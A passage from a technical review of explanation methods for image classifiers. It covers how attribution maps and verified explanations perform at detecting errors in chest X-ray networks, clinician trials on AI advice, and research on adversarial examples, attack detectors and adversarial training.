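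The data fit this account fairly well. Within single findings, the median AUC of DenseNet's enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Other differences may have contributed. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so some flags counted as wrong were probably right. Panels of radiologists labelled the images from the other hospitals. The Hanoi images also all show the chest from the same direction, unlike those from NIH.

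When the researchers fitted new weights with labelled cases from each hospital, enrichment still didn't help detect wrong flags. It did help detect missed findings, where a network fails to flag a disease that is present. The AUC rose by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and new hospital. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives, probably because many had strong evidence that fell just short of the threshold.

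#### How far the result extends

The maps did depend on what the networks had learned, since randomising the final layer produced maps almost unrelated to the originals. They did not warn of errors, however, because a confident false positive usually comes from image features that strongly raise the network's score for the disease, and these features tend to lie in the chest, as they do when the network is right. The total strength of a class activation map does not help either, because it gives the same information as the logit.

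Patterns seen in small samples may not hold in larger ones. In Poudel and Veksler's lung cancer study, LIME mostly highlighted regions outside the lungs when the networks were wrong. On the much larger set of X-rays, LIME maps for the Stanford images that DenseNet wrongly flagged were, if anything, more concentrated on the chest than maps for those it correctly flagged (AUC 0.411).

However, being inside the chest is a very easy test for a map to pass. Hardly any of DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps had an enrichment below 1, so there were few implausible maps to catch. A score that checked whether the map covered the usual location of the specific disease might do better, although the maps may be too inaccurate for that. On 520 findings at Stanford, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area marked by radiologists 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. Other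 radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, chose one inside the area 88.8% of the time. Chapagai and colleagues also didn't test whether disagreement between explanation methods predicts errors, and they didn't use explanation methods designed for transformers.

Maps may still help detect a change in the images. At Stanford, DenseNet's maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings with enough flags to compare. But the transformer's maps shifted in both directions, and a shift didn't show whether its decisions had become less reliable.

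Resetting the threshold would be a simpler and more direct remedy for the most serious problem at the new hospitals. With thresholds from NIH, DenseNet's detection rate for edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, even though the network still ranked patients with edema well above those without it. Chapagai and colleagues therefore recommend using labelled local cases to reset the threshold instead of to calibrate maps.

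### Verified explanations

A more favourable result comes from a method that measures the size of an explanation instead of its location. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, introduced verified explanations, which come with a mathematical guarantee. An explanation is a set A of pixels. If A stays fixed, no change of up to ε in each of the other pixels can alter the predicted class:

for every x′ with x′ = x on A and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε elsewhere, f(x′) = f(x)

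Here f is the predicted class, and ε is typically a few percent of the brightness range. The explanation is optimal if no single pixel can be dropped from A without losing the guarantee. A smaller explanation may still exist, but finding the smallest one would take far too long.

The VeriX algorithm goes through the pixels one at a time, starting with those that seem to affect the prediction least. At each step it uses a verifier, a program that proves statements about neural networks, to check whether changing this pixel together with all those already set aside as irrelevant could alter the predicted class. If the verifier proves that it couldn't, VeriX sets this pixel aside too. Otherwise VeriX adds the pixel to the explanation, and the verifier normally returns an altered image that the network classifies differently.

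The result often includes pixels that people would ignore. For a handwritten 2, it included some of the black background, because white pixels there could have turned the digit into a 0 or a 3.

The Anchors method also searches for a part of the image that is enough to preserve the prediction, but it tests this only on samples. The VeriX paper placed other images behind the anchors of 100 digits, and only 37 anchors preserved the prediction in all 1,000 attempts. VeriX might also fail this test, since its guarantee covers only small changes, not a completely new background.

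#### Why wrong predictions need larger explanations

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX, and found that explanation size differs between right and wrong predictions. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the average explanation had 177 pixels when a small network was right and 399 when it was wrong. These averages exclude the few images for which no change within the limit could alter the predicted class.

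A likely reason is that wrong predictions tend to lie closer to the boundary between two classes. Consider an invented linear classifier with ten pixels, in which changing any one pixel by up to ε can reduce the predicted class's lead over the runner-up by at most 0.5. If the lead is 2.2, four pixels can vary by up to ε, because together they can reduce the lead by at most 2.0. The other six have to stay fixed, so they form the explanation. If the lead is only 0.7, just one pixel can vary, and the explanation has nine pixels.

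In this example, the size of the explanation is just another way of expressing the lead. In a neural network, it also reflects how sharply the scores change around the image, so it could contain information that the probability lacks. Enrichment measures neither the lead nor this sharpness, which may be why size is the better warning sign.

#### Detecting errors by size

Wu and colleagues tested this on 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions each for digits and traffic signs. They describe size alone as competitive with the highest class probability. For each dataset, they then trained a simple classifier on 700 of the 1,000 cases to recognise errors from both size and probability. It was right on 82% of the remaining 300 cases for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Other types of classifier did about equally well. Because these detectors used both measures,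 their accuracy doesn't show how much adding size improves on probability alone, the question Chapagai and colleagues asked about enrichment.

An accuracy of 82% would also be less impressive in normal use, where errors are rare. Suppose a network misclassifies 60 of 1,000 images, and the detector is right 82% of the time on both correct and wrong predictions. It would catch about 49 errors but raise about 169 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

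Explanation size was better at detecting images that belonged to none of the classes. When the researchers gave a digit classifier greyscale images of everyday scenes and traffic signs, explanation size separated them from digits with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.98, higher than those of the class probability. But photographs look very different from digits, so this is easier than spotting a badly written 7.

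The main obstacle is computation. The digit network that produced the 177- and 399-pixel figures has only two hidden layers of ten units each. VeriX+ took about 28 seconds per explanation for this network, and about 250 seconds for a small convolutional network that distinguishes ten kinds of traffic sign in 32×32-pixel images. A standard 224×224-pixel photograph has 49 times as many pixels, and verification also gets much harder as the network grows. The results are encouraging, but the method is not yet a practical check for a network as large as ResNet-50.

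### How people respond to wrong advice

A person looking at an explanation can use knowledge that a numerical score doesn't include. A radiologist who sees a map centred on a rib might recognise that the supposed nodule is a healed fracture. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Even without an explanation, wrong advice can strongly influence experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated the mammograms correctly.

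| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. They still show how effective an explanation would have to be to protect readers from a convincing error.

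#### Where explanations helped

In an experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy averaged 79.1% among those who saw only the AI's predictions and 83.8% among those who also saw explanations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 8 percentage points, so the benefit could be small.

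Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a lesion and the accuracy on images without one. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so accuracy on lesion-free images was about 68% without explanations and 77% with them. The explanations helped radiologists avoid false alarms but did not help them find more lesions. This trial comes closer than most to showing that explanations help people catch errors, although some of the false alarms may have been the radiologists' own rather than the AI's.

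In a larger trial, described in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 people to look for bleeding inside the skull in 50 head CT cases. Each person saw every case three times in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The trial later appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that the participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees, and that the advice was wrong in 20% of the cases.

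Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. For someone who is right 70% of the time without AI, this would raise accuracy to about 81%. The annotations also made participants less likely to reject correct advice, an error that did more harm in this trial than accepting wrong advice. They didn't significantly reduce reading time.

The figure of 1.84 can't show whether the annotations help people catch the AI's errors, because it covers only cases in which the AI was right. It also includes the benefit of being told the right answer, which can be large without any explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found that seeing a model's estimates of the age of a pregnancy, without explanations, reduced ten sonographers' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. A fair test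 of explanations has to compare how people perform with the prediction and its explanation to how they perform with the prediction alone.

People with less expertise may gain more from explanations. The title of Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, indicates that doctors who were not specialists in the task benefited when the advice was correct.

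#### Where explanations hid errors

The benefits are less certain when the AI is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised survey by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written case descriptions. Showing explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. In the wolf and husky experiment, by contrast, fewer students trusted a bad classifier after seeing its explanations, but they were judging the classifier as a whole rather than individual predictions.

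In *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, a chest X-ray study with 220 physicians, Prinster and Mahmood (2024) varied both the type of explanation and whether the AI's advice was correct. Local explanations were about the particular image, and global ones were about how the AI works in general. In the press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), RSNA warns that doctors may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray, as attribution maps do.

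Other studies suggest that people may do better without an explanation. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) describes a "white-box paradox", in which explanations have no effect on diagnoses or make them worse. In an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, clinicians resisted wrong advice better and performed best overall when they saw only the model's prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

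Explanations may be useful even when they don't improve accuracy. Digital Health Insights reports that explanations written by a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' accuracy compared with the prediction alone, but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. That could help them decide when to be cautious or ask for a second opinion.

### What separates the cases

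#### The accuracy of the AI and of the explanation

If explanations make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong, that would account for much of the apparent conflict between trials. Suppose that explanations raise people's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI is right and lower it by 10 points when it is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the overall effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +2 points. If it is right 60% of the time, the effect is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 point. The same explanations would look helpful in the first trial and harmful in the second, although in both they make people less accurate when the AI is wrong.

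An overall improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors. Trials need to include enough wrong predictions and report the results for them separately. In the head CT trial, each participant saw wrong advice on only about ten of the 50 scans.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations, finds that explanations help when their correctness matches that of the AI's prediction. People do worse when the AI is right but its explanation contains a lot of incorrect information. When the AI is wrong, people tend to agree with it if the explanation is correct, so a visibly wrong explanation is safer.

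The X-ray results suggest that this combination is uncommon. Most maps for wrong flags were centred on the chest, just like those for correct flags, so a radiologist who checked only whether the map highlighted a plausible area would have accepted nearly all the wrong flags.

#### The format and order of the information

How an AI presents its reasons can affect how misleading it is. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats for a language model's explanations in radiology. According to the news report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to that format. These explanations were text, so the result may not carry over to heatmaps.

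In the *Nature Medicine* study that HospiMedica reports, people also relied more on the AI when they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion. The study suggests asking users to commit to an initial diagnosis first. This would make use of people's strengths, since they outperformed the AI on images with atypical features or irrelevant artefacts, while the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle.

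People who give their own answer before seeing the AI's may stick to their mistakes. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals, who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. Asking for a diagnosis first is therefore most useful when the AI's errors are the main concern. If the AI is much more accurate than its users, asking first could reduce the number of correct diagnoses.

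## What explanations show about adversarial examples

Most explanation methods for images look for a visible cause, such as a patch of snow or a tennis ball. An adversarial example may not have one. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, give the usual definition. If a picture x belongs to class c, the altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example if

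f(x + δ) ≠ c and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the predicted class, δ is the change to the picture, and ε is a limit on the size of δ, small enough that people can't see the difference. Researchers measure that size with several norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures, and the L0 norm is how many numbers changed.

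A common L∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number in the picture by about 3% of the brightness range. A 224×224 colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the wrong class's lead over the true class is a linear function of these numbers, with weights that average 0.001 in absolute value. If the attacker moves every number by 8/255 in the direction that favours the wrong class, each change adds about 0.00003 to the lead on average. Together the changes add 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7, which multiplies the ratio of the wrong class's probability to the true class's by more than 100.

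This averages about 0.08 for each of the 60 superpixels, so no single one necessarily stands out. Hiding a superpixel also hides any part of the original object in it, so LIME's coefficient combines the effect of the attack with the effect of the object.

If the original picture is available, subtracting it from the altered one shows exactly which pixels changed. Someone who has only the altered picture can't do this and may use an attribution map instead.

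### Maps of altered pictures

*Grad-CAM* describes an attack on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The attack made the network VGG-16 assign a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and probabilities close to zero to both animals' classes. The maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the right animals.

The Grad-CAM map stays the same while the classifier's answer changes completely, so the map can't explain the change. The paper presents this stability as a sign that Grad-CAM is fairly robust to attacks.

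Carleton College's *Adversarial Explanations* compares LIME, Anchors and Shapley values on three photographs before and after attacks on a ResNet-50. Before the attack, the network correctly classified a picture of a Bengal cat with a probability of 0.63. Afterward, it classified the picture as an altar, and the explanations covered more than half of the image. The strongest areas in the Shapley map each added 0.15 percentage points to the probability, compared with 0.6 before.

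In the second photograph, the attack changed the classifier's answer from German shorthaired pointer to vizsla, a similar breed. LIME highlighted the dog's head, and the other two methods highlighted most of its body. LIME and Anchors also included some background. The third attack lowered the probability of "Persian cat" from 0.99 to 0.26 but didn't change the answer, so the result doesn't meet the definition of an adversarial example.

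Carleton College suggests that the network classified the image as "altar" because it could no longer detect the cat's features and relied on the sloping surroundings instead. This sounds plausible, but the surroundings were also there when the network classified the image correctly. Restoring the original pixels only around the cat, and then only on the cat, would have tested this explanation. A scattered map isn't a reliable sign of an attack, since an uncertain prediction for an ordinary photograph can also produce one.

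### Testing LIME when the cause is known

Adversarial examples are useful for testing explanation methods because the researcher knows what changed the classifier's answer. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) tested LIME this way on a network that detects singing. The network's input is a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is at each moment, so LIME can divide it into regions as it would a photograph. They used 20 rectangular regions and 8,192 samples per explanation.

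In a first test, visible marks were drawn on spectrograms of music without singing until the network classified the music as "singing". In the examples given, LIME's top three regions correctly identified the marks.

LIME did much worse with changes designed to be imperceptible. Praher and colleagues divided each change into the same 20 regions and applied only the parts in LIME's top three regions to the original recording. If LIME had found the cause, these parts should usually have changed the answer, but they did so in only 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the type of attack and the direction of the error. Choosing the regions where the change was largest worked better for almost any number of regions, but this requires knowing the change.

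For some recordings, altering a single region changed the classifier's answer. LIME ranked that region first in fewer than half of these cases, which is much better than the 5% expected from guessing but too unreliable for a diagnosis. R² was on average only slightly higher when LIME was right, and its ranges for right and wrong explanations overlapped heavily, so a user couldn't have relied on it to tell them apart.

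Some of these failures may occur because LIME explains the whole score, not the change from the original input, which it isn't given. Suppose the network outputs "singing" when the score is above 0.5. One region contributes 0.4 because it sounds a little like a voice, and the attack raises another region's contribution from 0 to 0.15. The score rises from 0.4 to 0.55, so the altered region caused the error. LIME would still be right to rank the unaltered region first, because hiding it lowers the score more, but that ranking would mislead someone looking for the cause of the error.

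LIME may still be better than the alternatives. Praher and colleagues cite a study by Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer, who altered only selected segments of photographs in their attacks. LIME found the altered part better than the other methods they tested.

### Visible patches

Some attacks are easy to see, such as a printed sticker placed next to an object or patterned glasses worn to fool a face-recognition system. These attacks change a few pixels a lot rather than every pixel slightly, so there is a distinct area that a region map can highlight.

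*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha et al., 2019) used integrated gradients to find the most important features of each picture and then masked them. Predictions tended to stay the same for ordinary pictures but change for attacked ones. The evidence for the wrong answer was more concentrated when the attack was one that works on physical objects, which fits the idea that patches are easier to locate.

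Covering the sticker, and then an equally large area elsewhere, tests whether it caused the error, as with any visible cause.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential explanation for invisible attacks, which Fidel and colleagues summarise. It argues that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the class. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns.

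For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature g is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · g(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the most damaging change within the limit:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · g(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose that for a feature g, y · g(x) averages 0.02 on ordinary pictures, and an attacker can lower it by 0.05. The feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but the attack brings the average to −0.03, so the feature then favours the wrong class. By contrast, the wheels and windows of a car are robust features because a tiny change can't remove them.

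Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered training pictures so that a network assigned them to other classes, then relabelled them with those classes. Most of the new labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained on this data still classified unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures far better than chance. The alterations, though invisible to people, must therefore contain real information about the classes.

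If this theory is right, a faithful explanation of an attacked picture may look meaningless. A map that spreads the evidence for "cat" over a car's paintwork could be accurate, while one that highlights a cat-shaped shadow could be wrong. The patterns also differ from shortcuts such as snow, because they remain predictive on new photographs that nobody has tampered with. Adding more varied backgrounds to the training data would probably not remove them.

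The theory also explains why an attack on one network often works on others, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same patterns. Running a suspicious picture through several classifiers is not a complete check, because the same attack may fool them all.

### The duality between explanations and counterexamples

A second theory applies to any classifier that gives exactly one answer for each input. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a relation between two kinds of minimal set:

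- An explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are.
- A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different prediction.

The theorem is that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise, some input could contain both, and the classifier would have to assign it to two classes.

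Suppose a classifier labels a picture "wolf" if it has snow and pointed ears, grey fur or both, and "husky" otherwise. "Wolf" then has two explanations and two counterexamples. The table shows the feature on which each explanation conflicts with each counterexample.

| Explanation of "wolf" | Counterexample: no snow | Counterexample: no pointed ears and no grey fur |
|---|---|---|
| Snow and pointed ears | snow | pointed ears |
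| Snow and grey fur | snow | grey fur |

Either list can be worked out from the other. An explanation must include snow to contradict the first counterexample, and pointed ears or grey fur to contradict the second. The smallest sets that do both are the two explanations, snow with pointed ears and snow with grey fur. Computer scientists call this a hitting-set duality because each set in one list must "hit", or contradict, every set in the other.

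The counterexamples also show how to change the answer with the fewest edits. If a picture has all three features, the answer can be changed by removing the snow, which takes one edit, or by removing both the pointed ears and the grey fur, which takes two. The closest picture with a different answer is therefore the one without snow.

Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the duality with a small network that distinguishes handwritten fives from sixes. They used black-and-white images and let only 20 pixels of a 5 vary. Any one of these pixels guaranteed the answer "5" if it was black, so there were 20 explanations of one black pixel each. The only counterexample had all 20 pixels white, which changed the answer to "6". That change is easy to see, unlike the changes in a typical attack on a photograph.

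Computing full lists for a photograph would be impractical because each step can take extremely long in the worst case, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features.

#### The duality for a single picture

These explanations hold for every possible input. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, distinguishes this result from a later duality for a single input. For the picture with all three features, the minimal sets of features that need changing are {snow} and {pointed ears, grey fur}. A feature is in some minimal explanation exactly when it is in some minimal change.

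*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) adds the limit ε, which links the theory directly to adversarial examples. The explanations then guarantee, as those of VeriX do, that no adversarial example exists within the limit while their pixels stay fixed. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) develops the idea and notes that if an input has no adversarial example within the limit, its explanation is empty, because no pixel has to stay fixed.

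An attacker therefore has to change at least one pixel in every minimal explanation. This doesn't apply to the regions that LIME or Grad-CAM highlights, because neither method guarantees that those regions are enough to preserve the answer. The duality also doesn't explain why such small changes can fool neural networks, since it also holds for classifiers that are hard to fool. The theory of invisible patterns addresses that question.

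### Detecting attacks from explanations

A program might be able to detect attacked pictures if their explanations are unusual. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used occlusion, masking one pixel value at a time. The resulting scores were more spread out for attacked pictures than for unattacked ones, as measured by the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles.

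The spread of a single map didn't detect attacks well when the network was very confident in the wrong answer. ML-LOO therefore also measures how each pixel affects neurons in the middle layers and trains a simple classifier to recognise attacks from all the spreads together.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, ML-LOO detected one strong attack on a ResNet with an AUC of 0.995. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its AUC for the same attack on another network was 0.958. But when Yang and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of ordinary pictures, it caught 7% of the attacked ones. It caught 88% when they allowed false alarms on 10%, but most alarms at that setting will be false if attacks are rare.

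Fidel and colleagues computed Shapley values for the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer rather than for pixels. They called the set of values for each picture its signature. On CIFAR-10, with 64 neurons and ten classes, each signature had 640 values. A second network learned to separate the signatures of ordinary and attacked pictures, with an AUC of about 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. It did about as well on types of attack it hadn't been trained on. The signature can be used to detect that something is wrong, but not to locate the cause in the picture.

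#### What later tests found

In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) tested the simpler version of ML-LOO, which uses the spread of a single map. Its average AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.90 on handwritten digits but only 0.51 and 0.61 for two networks on CIFAR-10. The test left out the middle layers and used integrated gradients, although Yang and colleagues had found that masking pixels worked best. The low CIFAR-10 scores are therefore evidence against only the simpler version.

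PASA detects attacked pictures by adding random noise to a picture and measuring how much the logits and the integrated gradients map change. Its average AUC was 0.83 on digits, and 0.80 and 0.93 for the two CIFAR-10 networks. The noise affected attacked pictures more than ordinary ones on digits but less on CIFAR-10, so a large change can indicate an attack on one dataset and an ordinary picture on another. Bhusal and colleagues also show that, in a simple one-layer network, the change in the map is proportional to the change in the output. This suggests that the map may add little information beyond the logits.

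Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-examined AmI, a detector of adversarial examples for face recognition. AmI strengthens neurons linked to features such as the eyes and nose, weakens the others, and flags the image if the model's answer changes. Its inventors reported that it caught 97% and 98% of attacks in two tests with visible patches. Ma and Ye got 19% and 40% with the default settings. They could reproduce the reported results only by adjusting one setting, and the value that worked ranged from 8 to 19 depending on the attack.

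The original test also contained only attacked pictures, so it couldn't measure false alarms. In one of Ma and Ye's experiments, AmI with a setting of 5 caught all 1,320 pictures that fooled the network, but it also raised an alarm for 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 pictures that the network still classified correctly.

#### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector also has to withstand attackers who try to avoid it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this is a very demanding requirement. Suppose a detector handles every change up to size ε, either by classifying the altered picture correctly or by rejecting it. One could then build a classifier that resists every change up to ε/2:

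1. If the detector accepts a picture, return its answer.
2. If it rejects the picture, search within a distance of ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return the answer for that one.

The unaltered original is within ε/2 of the input, so the search always finds something. Anything it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's output for it must be correct. The search would be far too slow to use, but the proof gives a way to check whether a claim about a detector is believable.

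Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed at the time. One detector supposedly handled 75% of pictures correctly under attack, while the best classifier was right on only 30% against changes half as large. The main reason was that most of the researchers had not tested their detectors against attacks designed to avoid them. One of the other two detectors, by Jha and colleagues, had results that implied a robust accuracy of only about 30%.

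Fidel and colleagues left tests against such attacks for future work. *PASA* includes these tests and reports that its method remained competitive. *FeatureLens* (2025) reviews newer detectors, including some that compare attribution maps from several layers, and concludes that detectors based on a network's internals are still vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

*Learning to Verify* (November 2026) trains a detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself. In one test, the detector had an AUC of 0.82, and 54% of the attacks still got past it. Without that training, its AUC was 0.01, far worse than guessing, and 99.8% of the attacks got past. The detector doesn't appear to rely on attribution maps, but nothing suggests that detectors based on them would be safer.

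### Robust training and clearer gradients

Adversarial training changes the network instead of screening its inputs. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L, a measure of error, on the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the most damaging change within the limit:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. A pattern that a tiny change can reverse no longer helps to lower the loss, so the network has to rely more on patterns that survive such changes.

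Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that adversarial training also makes gradient maps easier to read. The gradients of ordinary networks look mostly like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks follow the object's outlines and other visible features. This fits the theory of invisible patterns. Yang and colleagues cite related work in which the maps of adversarially trained networks were also less sensitive to small changes. They suggest that unstable maps may be partly caused by the network and not only by the explanation method.

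A clearer map from a robust network doesn't explain an ordinary network's error, because the two networks may use different evidence. Robust training can also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, and it protects only partly against attacks. According to Tramèr, the best CIFAR-10 classifier in 2021 that used no extra training data correctly classified about 79% of pictures under attacks with an L∞ limit of 4/255.

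*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a map can be very stable and still highlight a misleading region. For example, changing each pixel by 3% doesn't remove snow from a photo, so a robustly trained network could still use snow to recognise wolves. Its map might show this more clearly than the map of a normally trained network.

### Small changes that alter the map

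A tiny change to a picture can also alter its attribution map while the prediction stays almost the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises research showing this for several gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM. LIME's explanations can also be unstable. Galinkin cites experiments in which methods that hide or perturb parts of the input gave less consistent explanations after small changes than gradient methods did. A developer can also build a model so that LIME and SHAP misidentify what it relies on.

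A simple way to check the explanation of an ordinary misclassified photograph is to add a little random noise to several copies and explain each one. If the prediction stays the same but the highlighted regions move, the original map is weak evidence about the cause of the error. Stable regions are more credible, but random noise is much milder than a deliberate attack. If someone may have tampered with the picture, it is better to find the original file and compare the two.
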